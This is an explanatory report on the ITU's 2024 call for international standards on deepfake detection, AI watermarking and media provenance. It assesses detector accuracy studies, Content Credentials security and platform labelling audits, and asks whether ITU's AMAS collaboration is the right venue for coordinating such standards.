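# ITU's push for deepfake detection and AI watermarking standards at the AI for Good Summit 2024

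## What ITU is and what its leaders asked for in May 2024

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. It was founded in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals and became part of the UN in 1949, as Alexander recounts in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026). It has 194 member states, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. They use it to coordinate radio frequencies and satellite orbits, improve communications in poorer countries and agree on technical standards. More than 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations also belong.

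At a summit in Geneva in late May 2024, ITU's leaders called for international standards on AI-generated media. They wanted common ways to mark such media, to record where all media comes from, and to detect deepfakes, which are pictures, videos or recordings that AI has made or altered and that pass for real. Most of the calls came from Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States, ITU's Secretary-General, and Seizo Onoe of Japan, who directs the bureau that supports ITU's standards work. Member states re-elected both in November 2026.

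Neither official can issue a standard, however. That power lies with the members, and they use it slowly.

### How ITU makes a standard

ITU-T, the part of ITU that writes technical standards, calls its standards Recommendations. They are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, though ITU describes compliance as high.

Member states and companies draft standards in standing committees called study groups, each of which divides its topics into numbered "Questions". Study Group 16 (SG16) handled multimedia until the end of 2024, when ITU merged it with the cable television group, SG9, to form Study Group 21 (SG21) for 2025 to 2028. The groups work from members' proposals, which ITU's *Standards development* calls contributions, for new areas of work, draft Recommendations or changes to existing ones. A draft that the group agrees to develop becomes a work item and gets a provisional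 name, such as H.MMAuth.

Experts then work on the text until they think it is mature, and bring it to a meeting of the study group or one of its working parties. If the meeting agrees, the draft has "consent". According to ITU, this means only that the text is ready for a final review, not that it has been approved. Consent starts the usual approval procedure, in which ITU-T's secretariat posts the draft online and announces a "Last Call", a four-week period when members can comment.

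A draft that draws no comments, or only corrections of spelling and punctuation, can become a Recommendation straight away. Substantive comments can lead to changes in the text or send the draft back to the study group, which may fail to agree on it. ITU's *about aap*, a key to the procedure's status codes, also has a code for drafts that move to the Traditional Approval Process, which includes a formal consultation of governments. ITU-T also publishes Technical Papers, which explain a subject and are not standards.

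ITU coordinates its standards work with two other standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), through a partnership called the World Standards Cooperation.

ITU's leaders made their 2024 calls at the AI for Good Global Summit, which ITU holds every year in Geneva with some 40 other UN agencies and the Swiss government. That year's summit ran on 30 and 31 May. ITU added a new event on 29 May, AI Governance Day, and expected ministers and regulators from over 70 governments to attend. UN News' *Global AI summit tackles misinformation and deepfakes* (2024) reported 10,000 registrations for in-person attendance at the summit.

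### Five terms that people confuse

Suppose an editor receives a photograph of a politician taking a bribe and wants to know whether it is real.

Deepfake detection means judging from the media itself whether AI made or altered it. Detection software looks for traces in a picture, for example, and returns an estimate without needing help from whoever made the picture. An AI watermark is a hidden signal that the maker of an AI system places in the media the system generates, and a matching detector can read it. Provenance is the record of where a piece of media came from and how it was changed, such as which camera took a picture and which program cropped it.

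A fingerprint is a code that software computes from a picture, without altering it, and compares with stored codes. It helps only if someone has stored the original's code. A digital signature is a code made with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the data and whether it has changed since. Provenance data is often signed, as in Content Credentials, which use the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Intel, Microsoft and Sony.

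### What Onoe asked for

Onoe said in a press release on 16 May, two weeks before the summit, that he saw an "urgent need to address misinformation and deception techniques such as deepfakes" in every initiative on AI governance (ITU, 2024). He promised that the summit would bring together experts on authenticity and provenance to advance technical standards. On 29 May, he told a panel at AI Governance Day that deepfakes and misinformation were among the harms to mitigate, and that ITU was already working on standards to verify the authenticity and provenance of multimedia content (ITU, *AI Governance Day*).

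Onoe made his fullest statement on the morning of 31 May, in a speech of about six minutes. It is recorded in Digital Watch's automatic transcript, *The role of standards in shaping a safe and sustainable AI-driven future* (2024). Onoe said standards to verify content authenticity and provenance were "one of the top priorities" for the joint work on AI standards that ITU, ISO and IEC had just announced. He said a workshop on AI watermarking later that day would make sure everyone started "on the right foot".

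Onoe described a standard as a voluntary commitment to a new way of working together. Because every step needs consensus, he argued, the people who write a standard come to understand and trust one another, and this gives companies "the confidence to continue innovating and investing". He said standards can help the new AI industry reach a global scale only if the process behind them is inclusive and transparent, and that ITU, ISO and IEC could promise this because they hear all participants.

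Onoe argued for standards in general, and for ITU and its partners as the place to write them. His argument would apply equally well to a standard on video compression. He did not argue that a watermark or a provenance record would stop someone determined to deceive, and in this speech he did not mention deepfake detection at all. He also did not mention that consensus takes time. Bogdan-Martin was more open about this on 29 May, when she called governance in general a "sometimes frustratingly slow" but necessary process.

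Onoe said ITU had published over 100 standards on AI and was developing about 120 more. He told his listeners in government, industry, universities and civil society that it was up to them to drive that work with their own contributions and decisions.

### What Bogdan-Martin said, day by day

Summaries of the summit tend to run Bogdan-Martin's speeches together. They differ a good deal.

In her welcome to AI Governance Day on 29 May, which Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2024) transcribes, she spoke about AI standards in general and did not mention deepfakes or watermarks. She said standards could make AI systems more transparent, explainable, reliable and secure, and give the market certainty. She also said an ITU survey had found that 85 per cent of the agency's member states had no regulations or policies on AI.

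In *Keynote*, the prepared text of her speech of 30 May, Bogdan-Martin (2024) presented the summit's hopes as three wishes to a genie. The third was to make AI systems "safe, secure, and trustworthy". She gave the year's elections as her reason, calling 2024 the biggest election year in history and, with sophisticated deepfakes and disinformation campaigns on the rise, also the most contentious. She saw a threat to democracy, young people's mental health and cybersecurity. ITU had therefore convened leading experts in watermarking and content verification "to establish robust and reliable standards".

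Her most specific remarks closed the summit on the evening of 31 May. In *Closing remarks*, Bogdan-Martin (2024) said that plenty of watermarking techniques already existed, but "they don't work across different technologies". The transcript in Digital Watch's *Closing Remarks* (2024) confirms that she delivered the passage much as written. She then announced a "multistakeholder collaboration" to work on standards for AI content watermarks, media authenticity and deepfake detection. It would help to protect copyright and recognize AI-created content on a large scale by improving current standards and identifying where new ones were needed.

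Onoe's priority was authenticity and provenance, and that day's workshop was about watermarking. Within two days, Bogdan-Martin had added detection to the request, which is harder to standardize and calls for different experts.

### Werner's version for the press

Frederic Werner, ITU's head of strategic engagement, told UN News that one focus of the summit was how to develop standards "to combat misinformation and deepfakes". He gave watermarking as an example of a technique, describing it as "basically an invisible signature or a digital fingerprint" that can show whether a photo, audio file or video "has been altered" or comes from AI.

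This conflates three techniques, which is forgivable in a soundbite. A watermark is a signal inside the media, a fingerprint adds nothing to the media, and a signature proves who vouched for some data. Signatures are much better suited to detecting alterations than the watermarks AI companies use, because those watermarks are meant to survive cropping and compression. A standards committee has to treat the three techniques separately because each needs its own format and test of success.

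Others at the summit doubted that better labels would be enough. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, told UN News that much misinformation is social engineering, in which people set up fake accounts that seem to show support for a view and groom others into sharing it. Chowdhury called identifying deepfakes only "part of the solution". The objection is a good one, because a false claim typed by a fake account contains no picture to watermark or recording to authenticate.

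### The practical argument: too many detectors

The best argument for a standard came from someone outside ITU's leadership, Alessandra Sala, senior director of AI and data science at the picture agency Shutterstock. She wrote an article for ITU's website, *AI watermarking*, shortly before the summit and moderated a session of the workshop on 31 May. Her article explains that a watermarking system uses one algorithm to embed the mark and another to detect it. People cannot see the mark, but the detector can find it and trace it to the AI model that generated the content. Sala says that developers teach the model to embed the mark during training. Some do, but others add it when the model produces its output, or afterwards.

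Watermarking and detection algorithms come in pairs, so one company's detector may be unable to read another company's watermark, or even notice it. Anyone who wants to check a picture must therefore try all the available tools one at a time, and may still not know whether AI made it. Sala calls this costly, inefficient and ad hoc, and proposes a public registry of watermarked models together with universal detection tools.

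Suppose ten companies watermark their pictures and each offers a detector. If the first nine detectors find nothing, the editor has learned only that the picture probably does not carry any of those nine marks. If each detector wrongly flags one unmarked picture in a hundred, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the ten flags a genuine photograph is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent. A registry or a universal tool would save the editor nine visits, but it would not by itself reduce false alarms, because the same ten checks would still be run. To reduce false alarms, the companies would have to share a watermarking scheme or set stricter thresholds.

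Even when all ten detectors find nothing, the picture may still come from AI. Sala concedes that the watermarks now on the market "can be modified and removed". Open-source software makes this worse, since users are free to change the program and may remove the watermark. Sala would like the watermark to be a part of the model that nobody can modify or remove, but does not say how to achieve this and asks for more research. One idea in the article is to watermark all the training data, so that the mark does not depend on removable software.

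If everyone can run the detector, the editor can check a picture without asking the company's permission, but a forger can also keep editing a fake until the detector no longer flags it. Sala lists the pros and cons of publishing watermarking schemes among the unsettled questions, along with the need for a trustworthy party to hold a scheme's private information. Two more questions concern governance: who should provide the detectors, and whether a detector should catch all AI-generated content or only the output of a certain model.

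In light of this article, Bogdan-Martin's diagnosis of 31 May looks incomplete. She said that the techniques do not work together, which a standard can fix. The other half of the problem is that watermarks can be removed, and a common format does little to prevent that. It may even help attackers by giving them one scheme to defeat instead of several.

### The 90 per cent forecast

To convey the urgency of its call, ITU cited experts' forecast that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2025. The forecast opens the introduction to *Detecting deepfakes and generative AI* (2024), ITU's report on the workshop, and also appears in the executive summary.

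The 90 per cent figure deserves little weight. ITU attributed it to unnamed "experts", cited no study or method, and did not say what it is a share of. If it covers everything online, AI would have had to produce nine times as much by 2025 as people had posted in the whole history of the internet. AI would have had to produce far less if the figure covers only new web pages or new pictures. A later count of new articles, for example, therefore could not settle whether the forecast as printed came true.

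Even if the 90 per cent figure were correct, it would be little guide to the amount of deception, because most synthetic media serves gaming, better services and quality of life, as ITU notes in the same introduction. Sam Gregory, director of the human rights group WITNESS, told the workshop that the number of observed deepfakes was not yet that high. His concern is a sounder reason for wanting better tools than the 90 per cent figure. He worried about the time it takes to analyse each suspicious item and explain the result to the public, which would become a serious burden if the numbers rose.

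### Three expected outcomes, and a launch date

UNOG Newsroom's *AI For Good Summit 2024* (2024), from the UN's media service in Geneva, listed what the summit was supposed to produce:

1. ITU, ISO and IEC would highlight their commitment to a unified framework for developing AI standards, so that principles of AI governance turn into practical standards.
2. A new collaboration would coordinate standards for AI watermarking, multimedia authenticity and deepfake detection. The expected contributors were ITU, ISO, IEC, C2PA, the Content Authenticity Initiative (an industry group that promotes provenance data) and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards.
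3. An AI for Good Impact Initiative would link AI innovators with people who have problems to solve, and raise money to spread the solutions.

Only the collaboration, a forum for discussion among standards bodies later named the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS), deals specifically with deepfakes. The unified framework is broader. The date of its announcement is slightly uncertain because Bogdan-Martin's prepared text places it on 29 May, while Onoe's speech implies 30 May.

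ITU's report calls the decision to set up the collaboration "a key outcome of the workshop" of 31 May. But ITU slides that seem to have been made before the workshop already have a page headed "Launching AI Watermarking and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration", with the date 31 May 2024. The slides, which are on the website of the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, are themselves undated. They mention President Biden's State of the Union address of 7 March 2024, and the last entry on their timeline is also from March. They put the membership of the AI for Good online network at "26K+", while ITU's press release of 16 May put it at over 27,000 and Onoe's speech on the day of the workshop at over 30,000.

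The slides therefore probably date from between March and mid-May, although a presenter may have reused old figures. Sala's article also suggests advance planning, because it describes a "collaborative platform" as something the coming workshop aimed to create. ITU's staff had most likely planned the collaboration weeks before the participants endorsed it. This is common at international meetings and not improper, but it makes the workshop weaker evidence that the companies and standards bodies in the room had themselves concluded they needed a new forum, or that they wanted ITU to convene it.

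The name on the slide covers watermarking and authenticity. By the evening of 31 May, the name also included deepfake detection.

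## Detecting fakes and proving origin as two approaches to standardize

The workshop on 31 May 2024 opened with a session on the harm deepfakes do, followed by separate sessions on detection and proof of origin. Proof of origin relies on honest people to mark or sign what they make so that others can check it later.

Detection's great advantage is that it doesn't depend on the faker labelling the fake. Anyone who fakes a photograph of a politician taking a bribe can use an open-source model that adds no watermark or provenance record. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report that mostly recommends provenance, still calls detectors the main line of defence against such misuse. Andrew Jenks, who co-wrote the report, chaired C2PA in 2024 and spoke at the workshop.

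### How detectors work

Peter Eisert of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin described to the workshop the clues that can reveal a deepfake. Face-swapping software may leave artifacts, such as blurring or a seam where the new face meets the original head. The fine noise in a picture may differ between the face and its surroundings. In a video, the shape or pose of a face may change abruptly from one frame to the next. Other clues are in what the picture shows, such as a speaker who never blinks or light that falls on the face from the wrong side.

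Engineers can program a detector to look for clues like these, or train a neural network on a large collection of real and fake pictures until it can tell them apart. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, analyzes one frame at a time. To catch faults that appear only over time, developers add a recurrent network, which carries information from frame to frame. ITU calls this combination "region-based", but that term refers to a different design, which locates objects in a picture.

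A network trained to tell real images from generated ones learns whatever separates the two sets. This may be a trace that one generator leaves, or an accident of how the data was collected. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), differences in compression and resolution distorted results on GenImage, a benchmark with millions of generated images. A detector could therefore do well on it by detecting how a file was saved. Images from a new generator may lack the traces a detector has learned, which leaves it nothing to recognize.

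Touradj Ebrahimi, a professor at the Swiss university EPFL, proposed training detectors on pictures degraded by compression, blur and noise, so that they can handle the degraded pictures that circulate online. Wang Ce of the China Mobile Research Institute listed other ways to improve detectors, including training on examples designed to fool them. Wang also warned that text-to-video models would extend deepfakes from swapped faces to entire synthetic scenes, which they have since done.

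### What a detector's score means

Li Wenyu of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology presented three measures of a detector's performance.

*Accuracy* is the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly.

*AUC*, or area under the curve, measures how well a detector's scores separate fakes from real items, regardless of the threshold for calling something fake. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

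*Average precision* is based on precision, the share of flagged items that are fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but usually flags more real items too. Average precision summarizes this trade-off by averaging precision across thresholds.

Accuracy is the easiest measure to understand, but it is badly misleading when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 items, 1 per cent of which are fake, using a detector that catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real items.

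| | Flagged as fake | Passed as real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake items | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Real items | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector is right about 950,000 items, so it is 95 per cent accurate. Yet only 9,500 of its 59,000 flags, or 16 per cent, are correct. A program that called everything real would be 99 per cent accurate. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 per cent of the real items.

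AUC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common fakes are. Average precision changes with the proportion of fakes, so it means little unless the tester also reports that proportion.

Test collections can be lopsided in the other direction. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 difficult images, 79 of them fake. A program that called every image fake would be 79 per cent accurate, so they ranked the detectors by a measure that gives such a program zero. Commercial services typically did best. Some detectors ordered the images roughly correctly by how likely they were to be fake, but still classified them poorly because their default thresholds were badly set. A hundred images are too few to rank 36 detectors precisely, but the finding about thresholds matters to anyone writing a standard. A newspaper would learn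 very little from a certificate of 95 per cent accuracy without the threshold and the rate of false alarms.

### The pulse that was supposed to be missing

Blood flow slightly changes the colour of the face with every heartbeat, and software can recover the pulse from an ordinary video. ITU states in its workshop report that deepfakes "cannot recreate these colour shifts with high fidelity", which would make the pulse a good test.

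But Eisert's own group showed that deepfakes can have a realistic pulse, which comes from the person in the "driver" video that supplies the fake's movements. For *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (2025), Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues filmed twelve people, recorded the heartbeat of some of them with medical sensors, and swapped their faces. The software's heart rate estimates were off by an average of 1.80 beats per minute in genuine videos, 1.85 in fakes made with the group's own method, and 3.24 in fakes from the open-source program DeepFaceLive. The journal received the paper four months after the workshop.

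Seibold and colleagues think that differences in blood flow across the face may still reveal fakes. Their first detector of this type had an AUC of 0.874, a result they call preliminary.

Some fakes are made by using AI to animate a single photograph, so they have no driver to inherit a pulse from. A pulse detector ought to do best on these. Harraq and Aldwairi (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, found that a crude measure of colour changes in the face separated such videos from real ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. But a purpose-built pulse reader reached only 0.87, and the crude measure worked just as well on the background, which has no heartbeat. Adding an artificial pulse to the fakes barely increased the share that the detector classified as real, from 2.0 to 2.5 per cent. It had been picking up a faint flicker that AI adds when it makes a video from a still.

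Worse, when Harraq and Aldwairi trained face-based detectors of this kind on one collection of videos, these labelled over 99 per cent of the real videos in another collection as fake. The detectors had largely learned to recognise where a video came from. A standard that endorsed the pulse test in 2024 would have endorsed a plausible but wrong explanation of why detectors work.

### Detectors on recent fakes

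*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected media that people had flagged as suspicious on social media or sent to TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, during 2024. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. The study tested nine open-source detectors on it, three for each medium. Their AUCs had been between 0.87 and 1.00 on the data used in the detectors' original papers, but fell to between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new collection.

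Commercial detectors did better, with top accuracies of 78 per cent on video, 82 per cent on images and 89 per cent on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the people labelling the recordings sometimes relied in part on commercial detectors. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts would get at least 90 per cent right.

By 2026, the fakes had improved again. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent detectors on 271 real videos and 2,420 short fakes of a person speaking in public, made with seven recent generators. The detectors had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.70, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on a benchmark made up largely of swapped and animated faces. Human viewers, who watched without sound, recognized 52.6 per cent of the fakes and 76.0 per cent of the real videos.

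All nine detectors in this test were trained on FaceForensics++, a collection published in 2019. The result therefore shows how poorly old training carries over to new fakes, but it doesn't show what a company with fresh data could achieve. Microsoft's experience is more encouraging. Young and colleagues speculate that a proprietary detector may be about 95 per cent accurate when it is familiar with the generator and nobody has tried to fool it. Chandra and colleagues also found that retraining one video detector on part of their collection raised its AUC from 0.63 to 0.82.

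Detectors can catch up as long as someone keeps retraining them on new fakes. This makes a detector a poor thing to standardize, because a method that was good when a committee began its work could be obsolete by the time the members approved the standard.

ITU lists three areas for possible standards in its account of Li's talk:

- **Active defence and traceability.** This includes hidden watermarks, blockchain records that make testing transparent, and real-time monitoring with connected devices.
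- **Algorithms and models.** Standards could cover datasets, detection techniques and how well a detector adapts to new kinds of fake.
- **Hardware.** Standards could cover the accelerators needed for real-time detection, and benchmarks of their performance.

Shared datasets and benchmarks look the most useful because buyers could compare products on the same test. They would need regular replacement, for the reason just given. "Active defence" is mostly another name for proof of origin.

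### How media can carry proof of origin

Better generators do not make digital signatures easier to forge. A signature can also defend a genuine picture, which no detector can do. Young and colleagues argue that if someone dismisses a real photograph as a deepfake, the only trustworthy protection is a signature on the original.

Content Credentials, which Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe and Jenks presented to the workshop, put this idea into practice. A camera or program writes a *manifest*, which states how the picture was made, who edited it and whether AI was involved. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if the protected data in the file change. It then signs the manifest with a private key and attaches a certificate that identifies the signer. Anyone can use a validator program to check the signature, look up the signer on a list of trusted signers and recompute the hash. Leica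 released the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

A valid manifest does not show that the signer told the truth. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a manifest also cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

Watermarks and fingerprints can help when the manifest gets lost. A watermark has little room for information, so it often holds just a reference number that leads to a fuller record elsewhere. Software computes a fingerprint from a coarse version of the picture, so minor edits change the fingerprint little or not at all. But different pictures can produce the same fingerprint, so a person should check any match.

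Suppose an AI company uses all three methods on a picture. Someone takes a screenshot of it and sends that to the editor.

| Method | What is left after the screenshot | What the editor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Nothing, because the screenshot is a new file without the manifest | Nothing about the origin |
| Watermark | Often the reference number, which leads to the company's stored copy of the manifest | The picture probably comes from the company's system, but may have changed since |
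| Fingerprint | A similar code, which helps if the company stored the original's | The picture resembles a known one, and somebody should compare them |

The screenshot's hash will not match the original file's hash in the stored manifest, so the editor cannot be sure that nobody altered the picture on the way.

Young and colleagues identified 60 possible combinations of results from the three methods. Only 20 justify high confidence. In these, either the manifest is still attached and passes every check, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. These are counts of combinations, not files, and most files today have no credentials at all.

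### Other systems at the workshop

Jon Geater of DataTrails presented SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), a framework under discussion at the Internet Engineering Task Force. It mainly adds a separate, tamper-resistant store for provenance records. If a picture loses its provenance record, people can reunite the two, and nobody can destroy or backdate a record without being noticed. This would help the editor with the screenshot if a watermark or fingerprint leads to the right record.

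Ebrahimi, who also chairs the committee behind the JPEG image format, introduced JPEG Trust, a framework for annotating images securely throughout their life, with building blocks for more elaborate uses. In May 2024 it was still a planned international standard, due for publication that year. C2PA's specification was already in use but came from an industry coalition.

Hu Zhengkun of the Chinese AI company SenseTime described a watermark designed to meet China's labelling rules. It uses neural networks to hide a signal in images, vector graphics, video and audio, and encryption keys to protect it. SenseTime says the watermark survives moderate cropping, compression, rotation and noise. ITU reports these claims without any test results, so they are only about as reliable as any vendor's description of its own product.

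### How proof of origin has held up

Watermarks survive ordinary handling much better than deliberate attacks. Young and colleagues report that skilled attackers can remove even state-of-the-art invisible watermarks, and that researchers have removed them almost perfectly with little loss of quality. They note that some laws nevertheless require marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove".

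Signed metadata also has problems. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed C2PA's security and concluded that its specifications do not meet their own security goals. Validators that C2PA had certified sometimes disagreed about the same file. Some signed media became impossible to verify within months, partly because certificates had expired. The same image file from a pilot project of Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising, but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence. They attribute the problems to the way the specifications use cryptography, not to the underlying cryptography, which is well tested. Careful standards work could fix much of this.

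The most common failure is that credentials are missing. They are optional, and most ways of uploading a picture remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, tested platforms' labelling in October 2025 by publishing 516 AI-generated posts on five large platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third.

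Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos and reported the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 per cent of the items. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok a third, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Meta, which owns Instagram, did not seem to add Content Credentials to pictures from its own AI tool, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

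But the system worked when both the AI developer and the platform took part. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, as the press standards body IPTC reports in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. The low scores are therefore due more to companies' choices than to the limits of the technology, and a better format would not have made Instagram display a label.

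### Context, privacy and the burden on consumers

Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS told the workshop that who made a piece of content may matter less than how they made it, its context and how it spreads. Context can show why somebody made a video and whether it is disinformation. Gregory also said that identifying creators raises privacy and data protection questions. For example, a signed name on a video of police violence could endanger the person who filmed it.

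A format can accommodate part of this objection, because provenance data can record the device and the edits without naming anyone. Context is harder to accommodate. A genuine, correctly signed photograph of a flood can still mislead people if someone presents it as a different flood. An accurate record can also mislead if a platform displays too little of it. If a photographer uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from a real photograph, the manifest correctly records the edit, but a platform that reduces the manifest to the label "AI" makes the photograph look fake. Young and colleagues propose that validators show which part of the picture changed.

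Helena Leurent, who heads Consumers International, said that consumers will not have detection tools, so the burden of proof should not fall on them and AI-generated content should carry clear labels. This is a strong argument for labels that appear automatically, and the audits show how far platforms are from providing them. But once people get used to labels, they may take an unlabelled fake for a real picture. If signed photographs become normal, people may also start to distrust genuine pictures that have no credentials, such as a bystander's recording of an atrocity.

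The panel said that no single solution exists and that technology has to work alongside law, labelling, education and self-regulation. The provenance session reached a similar view of its three techniques. ITU writes that none is "durable enough in isolation", but that together they are robust and secure enough to ensure reliable provenance information.

That last claim was too optimistic. Young and colleagues also recommend combining the methods, but expect that governments and organized criminals could defeat all of them. They suggest showing the public only results backed by a valid signed manifest and leaving weaker evidence, such as fingerprint matches, to forensic investigators.

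## Whether ITU is the right place to coordinate the standards

The last session of the workshop on 31 May 2024, moderated by Sala, dealt with who should coordinate the work. Three of the seven speakers were senior officials of the bodies that hoped to coordinate it: Bilel Jamoussi of ITU, Silvio Dulinsky of ISO and Gilles Thonet of IEC. Three came from companies: Jenks of Microsoft, Rosenthol of Adobe and Geater of DataTrails. The seventh was Thomas Wiegand of the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute. ITU lists no panelist from a government, a consumer group or a human rights organization, although Leurent and Gregory had spoken earlier in the day.

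The session ended with an agreement to set up a collaboration "convened by ITU under the World Standards Cooperation", which became AMAS. ITU gives it four objectives:

1. Offer standards bodies a global forum on AI and the authenticity of media.
2. Map the existing standards, including those for watermarking, provenance and deepfake detection, and share lessons.
3. Identify gaps that new standards should fill.
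4. Support government policy and regulation, including the protection of privacy, authorship and the rights of content owners and consumers.

The work falls into three areas. Technical activities cover the mapping, communication lets standards bodies exchange information, and policy brings them together with governments.

Neither list includes writing standards. If AMAS finds a gap, someone still has to propose a draft to ITU, ISO, IEC or another body and take it through that body's procedure. AMAS can therefore succeed only by persuading others to fill gaps and stop duplicating work.

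ITU has a fairly modest role in AMAS, providing the secretariat. According to ITU's *AI and Multimedia authenticity standards collaboration*, Sala chairs the group, with five vice-chairs from EPFL, Adobe, ISO, IEC and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

### The case for a worldwide body

ITU, ISO and IEC have a far wider membership than any industry group. ISO has 170 national standards bodies as members, and IEC includes almost as many countries and about 30,000 experts, according to the joint press release in Digital Forensics Magazine's *AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration launches two papers* (2025).

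This matters because media crosses borders. If a photographer in Japan signs a picture, an agency in Brazil crops it and a newspaper in Nigeria prints it, the record helps the newspaper only if the software at every step can read it. A government that wants to require such records may also hesitate to write into law a format controlled by a few American companies. It can more easily cite a standard that its own delegates had a chance to change. Sala argues in *Standards and policy considerations for multimedia authenticity* that standards will reflect real needs if countries at all stages of economic development can influence the technical decisions. This goes further than Onoe's argument that consensus builds trust among the people who write a standard.

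Farzaneh Badiei, founder of the digital governance research firm Digital Medusa, gave another reason for a global approach in July 2025. Badiei told Le Poidevin of Reuters that harmful deepfakes can be more effective if the world has "patchworks of standards and solutions". For example, a forger can post a fake where local tools do not read its label, or strip the label in one place and publish the fake in another.

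Badiei's warning supports common standards, but not necessarily ITU as their coordinator. A single industry format would also end the patchwork if everyone used it. Le Poidevin says that no single international watchdog focuses on detecting manipulated material. AMAS does not fill that role, because it studies standards and does not monitor media.

### A specification that already worked

C2PA's specification was in use before AMAS existed. AMAS's own policy paper, *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards* (Buttle and Parokkil, 2025), describes C2PA's framework as "already widely adopted and influential" although it is not an ISO standard. "Widely adopted" is generous, since most files carry no credentials. But developers can already install software for it, including a program that reads, attaches and signs manifests, and tools that display credentials on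 a website.

An industry group can also bring together the companies that make cameras, editing programs and AI models, which can build a format into their products once they agree on one. An agreement among ministries does not get a format into products unless it becomes law.

The drawback of this speed is that the companies review their own work. The security problems that Golaszewski and colleagues found in C2PA's specifications suggest that more outside scrutiny would have helped. National standards bodies might have provided some of it, though a larger committee would not necessarily produce better cryptography.

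The two approaches can be combined. An ISO committee has been turning Content Credentials into an international standard, ISO 22144, which was still in progress in July 2025. This lets companies develop the technology quickly and gives national bodies a say before it becomes a formal standard. This division of labour is sensible, but it weakens the case for ITU because the best-known format is going through ISO. ISO and IEC also produced JPEG Trust.

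### Governments, large companies and access

The main objection to ITU as a venue is that governments and large companies have so much influence there. Member states make the final decision under the traditional approval procedure, and drafts depend on contributions from members, which favours companies that can pay engineers to write them and attend meetings.

This is a sensitive matter for provenance because of the privacy risks that Gregory raised. Governments that want to trace critics and companies that want to sell tracing tools may both prefer a standard that records more information than verification requires.

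The same interests are present in AMAS. Biometric Update notes that its participants include Adobe, Microsoft, Shutterstock and CAICT, which is run by a Chinese ministry. Rosenthol and Ebrahimi, who jointly lead the technical work, know the field well, but their own projects, Content Credentials and JPEG Trust, compete for attention in the field they were mapping.

Access is a smaller problem. People need a free ITU account to read AMAS's working documents and take part, while anyone can read C2PA's specification without registering.

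ITU answers such concerns by pointing out that AMAS is open to standards bodies, governments, companies, industry initiatives and "other relevant organizations". WITNESS has joined, which gives human rights groups at least one voice, but only ITU's members can approve a Recommendation. Much the same objection about large companies applies to C2PA, which does not have 194 governments to balance them.

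### What AMAS produced

AMAS presented its first two major papers and held a workshop at the AI for Good summit in July 2025, more than a year after the decision to create the collaboration. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* lists sessions on the collaboration, fact-checking and detection, and each paper.

The session on fact-checking included some organizations missing from the 2024 panel. ITU records contributions from TikTok, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and WITNESS. WITNESS, which runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, described helping journalists and fact-checkers during elections and conflicts. TikTok said it worked with more than 20 fact-checking partners, who covered over 60 languages. A file format cannot replace these services, because they depend on people who know the language and the local events.

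The first paper is the technical map, which the Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards* reproduces with a translation. It sorts standards and specifications into five groups:

- **Content provenance**.
- **Trust and authenticity**, methods for ensuring that media is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it.
- **Asset identifiers**, unique codes for pieces of media.
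- **Rights declarations**, which state how others may use the media, including whether they may train AI on it.
- **Watermarking**.

The map describes 34 items. ITU counts over 35, perhaps because the paper mentions a few related standards at the end. Nineteen of the 34 came from outside ITU, ISO and IEC, ranging from C2PA's specification to *robots.txt*, the file that lists which pages a website's owner wants automated visitors to avoid. Five came from ITU, one of them jointly with ISO and IEC. The only finished Recommendation among the five was a 2018 framework for trust-based media services.

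With so many organizations working on standards, somebody should keep track of them, and a neutral host like ITU is useful for that. But most of the work was happening outside ITU, which had no finished standard of its own for AI-generated media.

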